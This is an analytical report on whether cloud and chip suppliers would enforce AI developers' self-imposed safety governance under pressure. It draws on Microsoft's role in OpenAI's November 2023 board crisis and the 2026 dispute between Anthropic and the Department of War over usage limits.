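# Do compute and cloud suppliers enforce an AI developer's safety governance under pressure?

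## Compute suppliers, AI developers and the rules developers set themselves

Compute suppliers provide the computing power, or compute, behind artificial intelligence (AI). Some sell chips, some lease out data centres, and cloud providers rent out machines that they continue to control. The largest cloud providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Their customers include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Both are frontier developers, which train the most capable models of their day, and both have written safety rules for themselves and set up bodies to uphold them. Because these developers enforce their own rules, they can also choose not to. Their suppliers control machines they cannot do without, so in principle the suppliers could make them follow the rules. Whether suppliers would do so is disputed, and the record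 is short, with the main episodes dating from November 2023 and from 2026.

### Why developers depend on suppliers

A frontier model needs data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) says developers tend to rent computing power because of the upfront cost of building these centres and because of economies of scale. Costs have also risen quickly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, cites his forecast. The report examines Microsoft's deals with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic.

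Money alone does not solve the problem, because chips have been scarce. According to FTC staff, developers in late 2023 waited months to rent them, and one told reporters that it was "literally not possible to get access" without an existing contract or payment in advance. Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 IPO prospectus that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Most of the rest paid for training, research and the company's own use of Claude, so a supplier that cut Anthropic off would disrupt its work on future models as well as its current sales. Anthropic could not simply order replacement capacity, because it has to book much of its compute years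 in advance, according to *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026).

Moving between suppliers is slow too. Adapting a family of models tuned for one kind of chip to another takes significant engineering work and may reduce performance, according to a legal commentary, Mondaq's *What the OpenAI/Microsoft and Anthropic/Amazon Deals Reveal*. Anthropic spreads its risk by using chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It is also building more of its own infrastructure, as CNA reported in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Even so, it told investors that moving its workloads would be "costly, time-consuming", according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Google and Meta develop models in data centres they own, so they are largely their own suppliers and outside enforcement hardly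 applies to them.

### Four roles that one company can hold

A supplier's role determines what it can withhold from an AI developer. It may sell chips, rent out cloud computing, resell the developer's models or own shares in the developer, and it often does several of these.

A chip seller such as Nvidia can hold back the next delivery, which is a serious threat in a shortage, but only until the chips arrive. Whoever possesses a chip can generally keep others from using it, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Egan and Heim (2023) write in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that nobody can retract an exported chip or control what its owner does with it, while a cloud provider can restrict or shut off access at any stage.

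Suppliers keep some leverage after they deliver chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for international controls on AI, includes firmware updates among the things that authorities could deny to rule-breakers. Firmware is the low-level software that operates a chip, and a chip that misses an update will usually keep computing, so this leverage is weak. A switch inside the chip would provide much more. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design with many redundant security blocks, all of which an attacker would have to defeat without damaging the chip. The design is for future hardware, so a seller of today's chips cannot count on it. Leased chips fall somewhere between these two cases. CNA reports that Anthropic leases equipment from the chip company Broadcom and that neither side may cancel unless there is a default.

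A cloud provider keeps possession of the hardware it rents out, so it can suspend an account, cut the customer's allocation of chips or refuse to host a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to control AI hardware, rates these steps as deployable now because cloud companies already take them in the ordinary course of business. A customer can respond by moving to another provider or by running machines on its own premises, outside the provider's control. Contracts also affect how quickly either side can end the arrangement. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX, whose AI arm, SpaceXAI, trains the competing Grok models, and either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to a passage of SpaceX's prospectus posted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

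Heim and colleagues think a compute provider could probably use billing records and basic technical data to tell a training run from ordinary use of a finished model, and to measure how much compute each consumed. Without access to the customer's code and data, though, the provider cannot check whether the developer ran a particular safety test. It could therefore notice that a large training run had resumed without knowing whether the developer had met its own conditions for resuming it.

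A reseller has power over a developer's sales. Amazon, Google and Microsoft let their cloud customers buy access to Claude through existing accounts; they bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, the Hindustan Times reports. A reseller can drop a model from its catalogue or promote its own models harder, all without interfering with the developer's training compute. It may also care about release dates, because a safety review that delays a launch delays the reseller's product too. In at least one of the partnerships that FTC staff examined, the developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud level with those on its own service, so it could not launch a new model on its own service first.

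Shareholders can refuse further money and, where their shares carry votes, withhold consent. They can also have influence without votes. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024, and FTC staff found at least one partnership in which the cloud company's executives could consult with or advise the developer. But a shareholder gains when the developer's value rises, so it has a reason not to interfere with a profitable training run.

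Amazon and Google rent computing capacity to Anthropic, resell its models, own shares in it, design chips it uses, and sell rival models. Anthropic describes its cloud partners as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". It has told investors that relying on so few companies could create conflicts of interest and harm its access to compute, as Business Standard reported in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). A supplier with several roles has more ways to put pressure on a developer, but also more to lose by using them.

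Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, once said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, compute and data to continue the work itself. The two companies have since put some categories of research off limits to Microsoft, but its access to OpenAI's intellectual property runs until 2032, according to Mondaq. Microsoft therefore has less to fear from OpenAI's collapse than a supplier that only rents out compute would.

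### How a developer restrains itself

A developer's internal safety governance is the set of bodies and rules it uses to restrain itself. The board of directors is at the top. It oversees the company, and its strongest sanction is to dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did in November 2023. Some developers add a body that chooses directors, so that investors do not choose them all. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects part of its board, although the founders and employees acting together can overrule it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. If that is right, a dispute with the trust may not be about safety.

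The rules sit below these bodies. A published safety policy describes the dangerous abilities a developer will test its models for, and the safeguards it promises to have in place before it trains or releases a model with those abilities. The developer writes this policy and can usually rewrite it, and a supplier cannot hold the developer to a promise it has properly withdrawn. A release review is the internal check before a new model goes to customers, and the reviewers may delay or stop the launch. Limits on use tell customers what they may not do with a model, such as design weapons. These limits bind the customer first, but they also restrain the developer, which gives up the revenue from the uses it forbids.

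Pressure on these arrangements can come from inside or outside the developer. Internal pressure comes from staff, executives and investors, and the central example is OpenAI's 2023 crisis. In an internal dispute, both sides claim to speak for the customer, and the supplier has to work out which side does. External pressure comes from governments, competitors and the public, as in Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US Department of War over limits on use. In these cases the developer is usually united, and the supplier has to decide whether to support it. Suppliers can also apply pressure themselves, as investors if they own shares in the developer or as competitors if they sell rival models.

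### What a supplier can do under strain

Enforcement here means that a supplier uses, or credibly threatens to use, its power over compute to make a developer keep its own safety rules or respect its governing body's decisions. Support means helping a developer defend its safety rules against an outsider. Continuity means choosing to keep supplying whoever runs the developer, without judging its governance. Undermining means doing anything that makes a governing body's decision harder to carry out, whatever the supplier intended.

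Heim and colleagues use "enforcement" mainly to mean restricting compute for customers who break regulations, which have the state's backing. A developer's private safety policy usually lacks that backing, so a supplier needs some other basis for enforcing it, such as a contract clause, and a reason to do so.

A supplier may also apply its own acceptable use policy, a fifth act that people often confuse with enforcement. Every large cloud provider has such a policy, which sets out what customers may do with its service, and may suspend a customer who, for example, uses rented machines to attack other computers. This protects the provider and its other customers. One way to tell the two acts apart is to ask whether the supplier would have done the same if the developer had never written a safety rule. If so, it was applying its own policy, even if the developer's rules also forbade the conduct.

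### A board, a chief executive and a training run

Anthropic delayed the early training of a new frontier model for more than a month while it strengthened its safeguards against theft, NDTV reported in *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Suppose the board of a developer that rents its machines from a cloud provider votes to halt a training run, because the model has shown a dangerous ability and the safeguards required by the company's policy are not ready. The chief executive thinks the board is too timid and has the engineers restart the run overnight. The next morning, the cloud provider receives a letter from the chair of the board asking it to suspend the run, and another from the chief executive, who signed the contract, stating that the run is authorised.

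The provider's response counts as enforcement if it freezes the run until the board lifts its halt, or if it only threatens to do so and the chief executive backs down. The response counts as continuity if the provider replies that it takes instructions from the account's registered managers and changes nothing. The board may well feel betrayed, but the provider has not made the halt any harder to carry out. Lending the chief executive extra chips to make up for lost time, or moving the run to an account that the board cannot close, would make the halt harder to carry out. Either would count as undermining, even if the provider's sales team thought it was just filling an urgent order for a good customer.

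Suppose instead that the provider stops the run because the model has broken into another customer's machines. The board gets the halt it wanted, but only because the provider has applied its own acceptable use policy. Support becomes relevant only when an outsider intervenes. If a government demanded the model's release before the safeguards were ready, for example, the provider might back the developer's refusal in public or in court.

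The provider has a hard choice about whose instructions to follow. Its customer is the company, and in most companies the board outranks the chief executive. But the provider deals day to day with the people the company has authorised to run the account, and it may face a claim for damages if it freezes an expensive run on the word of the wrong person. A cautious lawyer would probably tell it to ask for a signed board resolution and wait for it, and the run would continue in the meantime. A chip seller would have no such choice, because the chips would already be in the developer's own building.

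### Questions for every real case

Real cases are messier, and the people involved seldom describe their conduct in these terms. Five questions help to sort them.

1. Was a safety rule or a governing body at stake? Suppliers and developers also quarrel over price, capacity and exclusivity, and a supplier's conduct in those quarrels has little bearing on safety.
2. Did the supplier know? A landlord can probably detect a training run. It cannot read the minutes of a board meeting.
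3. Did it have a right to act? The right might come from a contract, from voting shares or from the law, and a supplier without one would have had to break its own agreement.
4. What did it do? Conduct counts for more than statements, because a press release costs far less than a suspended account.
5. What did it stand to lose? Rent, resale fees, the value of its shares and a government's goodwill all belong in the sum.

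A supplier that did not know, or had no right to act, has not declined to enforce anything, so its inaction is weak evidence for either side. If a supplier defends a developer's safety limits and protects its own sales by doing so, its intervention does not show whether it would have done the same at a loss.

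## The view that suppliers back the business rather than the governing board

Some people think compute suppliers will side with a developer's business when it disagrees with the governing board, because they earn their money from the business. On this view, a supplier will protect the products and the people who make them, even if the board has the legal right to decide. The usual example is OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back five days later, after Microsoft had offered jobs to him and his staff. While the crisis was still going on, Kahn (2023) argued in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* that OpenAI had in effect handed control to Microsoft by relying on it for most of its cash and computing power.

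Much of the evidence on Microsoft's conduct comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, accused the company of betraying its nonprofit mission and Microsoft of helping. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reported in May that Musk had lost. His claims were about the nonprofit's mission and his donations, so the verdict did not settle whether Microsoft made it harder for the board to dismiss Altman. The testimony and documents from the case are still relevant to that question.

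### How the argument runs

The first argument for this view is that the supplier's income depends on the business. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Microsoft made money from OpenAI through payments for Azure cloud services, a share of profits and the return on its equity. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported in its trial coverage that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent Microsoft's board a memo in January 2023 projecting a $92 billion return on a cumulative investment of $13 billion. Nearly all of this money depended on OpenAI releasing products that people would pay for, and so on the researchers and engineers who built them. Microsoft had also diverted scarce chips from its own AI teams to supply OpenAI. Nadella called the arrangement a "massive dependency".

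A governing board can put a developer's products and staff at risk. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing* (Jones, 2023) pointed out that OpenAI's board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company Microsoft had invested in, and that its charter said its primary duty was to humanity. Microsoft could block some structural changes, such as a merger, but it had no vote on who ran OpenAI. A commentator told Fortune (2023) that investors had little formal say in OpenAI's governance but a lot of influence, because they provided the capital. The directors could still dismiss a chief executive whom the investors and most of the staff wanted to keep.

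The last premise is that a board controls the company, including its contracts, bank account and models, but not the employees, who can resign. California largely refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. If a supplier hires all the employees and gives them machines to work on, the board is left in charge of a company with no staff. Unless the supplier's contract forbids such hiring, the board cannot claim a breach, because the supplier has kept its servers running and made its payments.

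A supplier that can hire a developer's staff changes what a board would achieve by closing the company. A board that cares about safety might prefer closure to giving in, and at least one OpenAI director seems to have considered it. In an October 2025 deposition, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a director during the crisis, recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Another director, Helen Toner, replied to the effect that it would be consistent. But the research would then have resumed inside Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above it, and Microsoft's chief executive testified that the company's responsibility was to its shareholders.

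### Five days from Microsoft's side

Four of OpenAI's six directors decided to dismiss Altman: Sutskever, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, on Thursday 16 November that she would be interim chief executive. Microsoft heard on Friday 17 November, when Murati rang Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. That was 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman, according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit. At noon Pacific time the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. It also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as the board's chair, and he resigned from the company that day.

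Nadella revealed little in his first public statement, saying that Microsoft had a long-term agreement with OpenAI and remained committed to the partnership, and to Murati and her team. In court he said that his priority had been continuity for Microsoft's customers, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*. He also thought that the board owed its largest investor a fuller explanation than it had published.

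At 7:42 on Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman to ask for a call, adding, "I have one idea." That evening he forwarded a message from Smith, who had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (short for "responsible artificial intelligence"). Smith could file them when the state office opened on Monday, and Microsoft would then fund the company and support Altman "in whatever way is needed". NDTV's *Satya Nadella Proud Of OpenAI Investment Amid Elon Musk's Lawsuit* says that Microsoft had already established the subsidiary on the morning after the dismissal, but the texts suggest that the papers were still unfiled on Saturday night. In either case, Microsoft was preparing a company for the staff to join within about a day and a half of the dismissal.

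Altman was meanwhile negotiating his return, and one option was for the board to resign. Kahn reported that much of the impetus came from Microsoft, with support from other investors and from employees. The talks failed, and on Sunday 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Late that night Nadella announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. In the same statement he said Microsoft was still committed to OpenAI and looked forward to getting to know Shear.

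The staff letter followed on Monday 20 November. Its signatories called on the board to resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman, and said they might otherwise leave for the new Microsoft subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. By the end of the day, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, was among them and said that he "deeply regrets" his part in it (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023).

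In a television interview with Bloomberg that evening, Nadella said he wanted "some governance changes" at OpenAI because Microsoft should not learn of such decisions after the fact. Jones notes that Nadella would not say whether Altman was technically a Microsoft employee yet. Nadella did say that Altman was working with Microsoft wherever he was, and that he expected this to still be true the next day.

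On Tuesday 21 November, while Altman was discussing a new board with Shear and the remaining directors, he texted Microsoft's executives to ask what they thought of the candidates. The names were at first redacted in the court papers, but GeekWire later obtained a version that showed most of them. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud. Nadella objected to Bing Gordon, who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. Nadella proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined OpenAI's board the following March. Smith thought Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was too risky. Altman said he could accept Summers and asked the Microsoft executives whether they could too. Nadella asked to speak to Summers first.

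OpenAI announced Altman's return late that night, already Wednesday 22 November in Washington. Summers and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined D'Angelo on the new board, and the other three directors who had voted for the dismissal left. In return, the old board secured an internal investigation of Altman and kept him off the board, which he rejoined only in 2024. Meyer (2023), in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, nevertheless thought Microsoft had done better than if it had hired everyone, because it could expect fewer surprises from OpenAI and had avoided a quasi-merger that might have attracted competition regulators.

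### Why computing power made the threat credible

A threat to resign works only if the people making it are willing to carry it out. OpenAI's employees could have found well-paid jobs at other laboratories, but they would have split up and abandoned their current projects. They could have stayed together by joining the new company that Altman and Brockman were considering, but it would have lacked the computers they needed. New customers were waiting months for chips in late 2023, and a start-up could not have trained a successor to GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, while it waited.

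Microsoft could probably have equipped a new laboratory for OpenAI's staff and still delivered the supercomputers it had promised to OpenAI. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team*, written when the staff still looked likely to move to Microsoft, estimated that Microsoft would buy more than 400,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run large models, in 2024. It expected one planned OpenAI supercomputer in Arizona to hold more than 75,000 of them by the middle of that year. The agreement with OpenAI obliged Microsoft to deliver supercomputers of certain sizes, and SemiAnalysis believed that Microsoft was on course to far exceed those sizes. SemiAnalysis is an outside analyst without access to the full contract, but its estimate is the best available support for the claim that Microsoft could have hired the staff without breaching the agreement.

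The new laboratory would probably have had the software too. Microsoft held a licence to OpenAI's technology that excluded artificial general intelligence, and Nadella had claimed that Microsoft could continue the work if OpenAI disappeared. During the crisis he told a podcast interviewer that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". He later said in court that he was referring to the technology and had wanted people to keep their confidence in it, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Reassuring customers in this way would also have reassured engineers who were considering resigning.

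Pay was the remaining obstacle. Many employees held stakes in OpenAI and were about to sell some of them in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Kahn reported that investors were threatening to pull out unless Altman returned, so staff stood to lose money even if they stayed. Microsoft estimated that hiring the team and matching their pay and unvested equity would cost about $25 billion, nearly twice what it had committed to OpenAI since 2019. An engineer is also more likely to resign if she expects her colleagues to join her, and Microsoft's readiness to hire all of them gave her reason to expect that.

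The board had no comparable alternative. It could not quickly move OpenAI to another cloud provider, and OpenAI had yet to receive most of Microsoft's money. Albergotti (2023), in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment*, reported that much of the latest funding was cloud computing, which Microsoft released in tranches. If the board had held out, it would therefore have had to rebuild the workforce while depending on its opponent for computing.

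The board did look for an alternative. Sutskever testified that Anthropic expressed "excitement" about a possible merger in the days after the dismissal, as Drew reported for The Information. A merger could have given the directors a new chief executive, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and a second team of researchers. The talks did not lead to a deal. Even if they had gone further, the directors might well have needed Microsoft's permission, because the approval rights it acquired in 2019 covered mergers.

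### No evidence of a threat to withhold compute

There is no available evidence that Microsoft threatened OpenAI's board with a loss of compute. Kahn wrote at the time that Nadella "could threaten to cut off" OpenAI's computing power and suspend the next payment, and that Microsoft could do serious damage before OpenAI's lawyers reached a courthouse. Kahn was assessing Microsoft's power and did not report that Nadella had used it.

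The absence of a recorded threat is more significant because of the trial. Musk's lawyers chose the exhibits and had a strong reason to include a threat if they had found one, since it would have been clear proof that Microsoft was controlling the nonprofit. The evidence they produced was the subsidiary, the job offer and the texts about directors. But the public record is incomplete. Nadella also spoke with board members directly, and a hint over the phone might have left no record. The directors already knew that OpenAI used Microsoft's data centres, so they might have felt pressure without any threat.

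Witnesses disagree about how hard Nadella pressed for Altman's return. McCauley said in a deposition that Nadella wanted the old leadership restored, according to People Matters, while Nadella denied demanding it. He also denied that Microsoft had pressured the board, Republic World's *'Amateur City'* reported. But he testified that he needed to be the adult in the room and to make OpenAI function again by helping Altman return, according to The American Bazaar. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Microsoft was a defendant and McCauley and Toner, whose evidence Fortune (2026) also mentions, had lost their seats in the settlement. It seems safe to conclude that Nadella wanted Altman back and that the directors knew it, but the evidence does not show that he made compute conditional on Altman's return.

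Nadella had good reasons not to cut off OpenAI. Doing so would have disrupted Microsoft's own Copilot assistants, which ran on OpenAI's models, exposed Microsoft to a claim for breach of contract, and given OpenAI's staff another reason to leave for other employers. The job offer applied pressure and would have caused these problems only if people accepted it.

Microsoft did hold back money later, after Altman had returned to run OpenAI. Altman had asked for billions more in the autumn of 2023, and Nadella had seemed open to the idea but changed his mind after the crisis, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Microsoft reconsidered OpenAI investment strategy after Altman's brief ouster*. If that account is right, the dismissal alarmed Nadella as an investor, even though it ended the way he wanted, and he held back to limit Microsoft's exposure to an unstable partner.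 That is an ordinary commercial reaction and has little to do with OpenAI's safety rules.

### Whether safety was at stake

Shear made one of the best objections to reading the crisis as a defeat for safety governance. He wrote on X on 20 November that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", and that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. On his account, Microsoft intervened in a dispute about management and trust, and the directors had no plan to abandon the product.

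Later evidence complicates this without overturning it. In a report for the independent directors, Sutskever accused Altman of persistent lying and of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", according to Piedmont Exedra. The Verge (2026) reported that Toner testified about a pattern of deceit, resistance to oversight and manipulation of the board's processes. Some of the alleged deceit concerned safety reviews. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that Murati said under oath that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman told the directors that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to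 GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one.

The dispute did not involve a halted training run or a blocked release. Shear's word "specific" may be accurate, because the directors objected to a chief executive who they believed kept them from knowing what was going on. But a board cannot apply a safety policy if it cannot trust what the chief executive tells it about safety reviews, so the dispute was relevant to safety even if no safety decision triggered it. The dispute is still weak evidence of what Microsoft would do if a board stopped a particular model and published its reasons.

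Microsoft did not know whether safety was involved. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors and assumed there had been "jealousies" or poor communication. Musk's lawyer asked him why none of the people he suggested for the new board had a safety background. He answered that he did not think safety was the problem and the board needed enough maturity to keep OpenAI from collapsing. He had spent several days helping to overcome the directors' decision without knowing their reasons for it. The directors were largely to blame for that, but he prepared the offer without waiting to learn more.

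### Whether the staff needed Microsoft's help

The staff might have forced the board to retreat without any offer from Microsoft. By Friday night Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, had resigned along with Brockman and a handful of other researchers. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would follow. This was before Nadella had announced anything, and probably before he had discussed an offer with Altman. Nadella says he was reacting to the exodus. He said in a deposition that the worst outcome for him was for everyone to leave and "go to our competition". The planned sale of employee shares was also at risk, which gave people another reason to go.

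Microsoft did not create this loyalty to Altman, but its offer may have turned a large walkout into a nearly complete one. The board seemed close to a deal on Saturday, yet on Sunday it appointed Shear instead. It gave way only after Nadella had offered staff a place at Microsoft and more than 700 had threatened to take it. The timing fits the view that the offer mattered but doesn't prove it, since as many people might have threatened to leave without it. Sutskever testified that he reversed himself because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, which he would have feared even if the staff had been leaving for Google. He called his decision "a Hail Mary".

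The board also explained itself badly. It gave its own choice of interim chief executive less than a day to prepare. Sutskever has since said that the process was rushed and that the directors were inexperienced in board matters. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the directors came to distrust Altman but failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go. They did not show the staff Sutskever's report, so nobody can say how the staff would have responded to it. Some might have stayed, particularly because Murati had supplied much of its material.

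This objection limits the argument, because a supplier can hire only people who are willing to leave. A board that keeps its researchers' confidence is therefore much harder to defeat this way. The supplier also needs spare computing capacity, a licence to the developer's technology and a lot of money. Microsoft had all of these in 2023, and few other suppliers did. A developer that spreads its work across several cloud providers depends less on any one of them, but its staff also have more suppliers they could join.

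### Continuity for the company, undermining for the board

Microsoft's defenders can point out that it stood by OpenAI throughout. Nadella reaffirmed the partnership on Friday and again on Sunday night, and there is no sign that service to OpenAI or its customers was interrupted. Microsoft deserves credit for this, which this report calls continuity. But Microsoft also offered to hire OpenAI's staff. Without that offer, the board would still have had to persuade them to stay, but it would not have been competing for them with its own supplier.

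Microsoft undermined the OpenAI board's decision to dismiss Altman by preparing a company for him, promising to fund it and offering jobs to all of OpenAI's staff. Nadella may sincerely have been trying to keep the researchers away from rivals, as his testimony that he "wanted to hang on to the band" suggests, but the offer still undermined the board. How much it contributed to the board's defeat is uncertain, though it plainly weakened the directors' position on Monday. Microsoft never used its control of compute to make OpenAI respect the board's decision, so it did not enforce that decision at any point.

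The texts about the new directors are weaker evidence of undermining, because Altman asked for Microsoft's opinion and the old board was already negotiating its exit. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions, and Summers took a seat although Smith thought him too risky. Marc Toberoff, a lawyer for Musk, therefore overstated Nadella's role when he told reporters, according to California Insider, that Nadella had confirmed he personally vetted and approved the new directors. The texts are better evidence of motive. Nadella said he opposed Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies competing with Microsoft in AI, which is a commercial objection to people who were to oversee a nonprofit.

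## The view that suppliers defend a developer's safety limits when it pays them to

In 2023, Microsoft's income from OpenAI depended on the people the board had alienated, and Microsoft helped them. By March 2026, Microsoft also had money at stake in Anthropic, which the US government was punishing for keeping two safety limits. Microsoft asked a federal court to pause the punishment. On a more favorable view of compute suppliers, this filing shows that they care at least somewhat about a developer's safety commitments and will accept some political damage to protect a partner that keeps them, provided their own business is also at risk.

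The best argument for this view is that Microsoft had easier options. It could have stayed silent or dropped Claude from its products. It could also have pressed Anthropic to give in, since that would have protected Microsoft's sales as well as a court victory would. Microsoft may have urged compromise in private, but in public it opposed an important customer at a time when large American companies were avoiding fights with the White House. GeekWire reported that the New York Times' DealBook newsletter called the filing "a remarkable act".

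### Two limits and a deadline

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts of the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* of 27 August 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, used a version called Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Those partners had accepted a usage policy looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

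These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used the model. In autumn 2025 the department still demanded that Anthropic remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI would make possible.

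Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. He said the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Amodei, who had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor, publicly refused on 26 February.

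### A threat to Anthropic's computing supply

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. About an hour later Hegseth announced that "no contractor, supplier, or partner" of the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, and renting machines to Anthropic is a commercial activity. Read literally, Hegseth's order would have forced them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. If they had chosen the Pentagon, Anthropic would have lost most of its computing power for keeping its own safety rules.

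The formal decisions that followed in early March were narrower. The department designated Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the Secretary exclude a company from national security systems if an adversary might use its products to sabotage them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) lets agencies exclude risky sources from their information technology purchases. Both designations concerned what the government and its contractors could buy from Anthropic, and neither stopped a cloud provider from renting machines to it. During the first round of litigation, the Justice Department told the court that the military's contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

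The suppliers therefore faced the full threat only briefly. No cloud provider had to defy a settled legal order to keep Anthropic running, and the episode does not show what they would have done if the government had insisted on Hegseth's original wording.

### Claude stays on sale outside the department

Google, Amazon and Microsoft assured customers that Claude would remain available outside defence projects. The assurances came from spokespeople who talked to CNBC, and none of the companies issued a public statement, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. Microsoft's lawyers studied the designation and concluded that Claude could stay in the company's office software, GitHub and AI Foundry for every customer except the Department of War. Google kept offering Claude through Vertex AI, and Amazon kept offering it through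 Bedrock, its service for renting models, and GovCloud, its cloud for government work.

These assurances were about continuing service. They helped Anthropic a great deal, because customers might otherwise have taken Hegseth's post at face value and left. But the providers earn fees on every sale of Claude, and once the Justice Department had accepted that other work could continue, they were selling a lawful product, so a provider that had never heard of the two limits would probably have done the same.

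The providers complied with the designation within the Department of War. Microsoft excluded the department from its offer of Claude, and some defence contractors told employees to switch to other models, such as OpenAI's. Such compliance costs a cloud provider little. If Amazon helps a military customer replace Claude with another model on Amazon's cloud, it loses one resale fee, may well gain another and is still paid for the computing. The switch was expected to take six months, and The Decoder cites a Washington Post report that the military still used Claude in an attack on Iran after the designation.

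OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of the designation, and Altman later admitted that the timing looked "opportunistic and sloppy", GeekWire reported. Microsoft owned part of OpenAI, so it stood to recover some of its losses if the military switched to OpenAI's models. That makes its decision to defend Anthropic harder to explain by military sales alone.

### What Microsoft told the court

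Anthropic sued on 9 March. The next day Microsoft (2026) submitted a proposed amicus brief, which gives a court the views of someone outside the lawsuit. The brief supported Anthropic's request for a temporary restraining order, which would pause the designation under section 3252 while the court considered the case. It is nine pages long, and Microsoft states its position on the limits in a few sentences on two of them.

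Microsoft wrote that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, which matches Anthropic's first limit. Its position on weapons was narrower than Anthropic's, which covers lethal autonomous warfare in general. Microsoft objected to the possibility that "autonomous machines could independently start a war", and later restated this as starting a war "without human control". A drone that chose and killed its own targets in a war humans had already started would break Anthropic's rule but would not fall under Microsoft's objection. GeekWire wrote that Microsoft had aligned itself with Anthropic on both sticking points, but this overstates their agreement on weapons.

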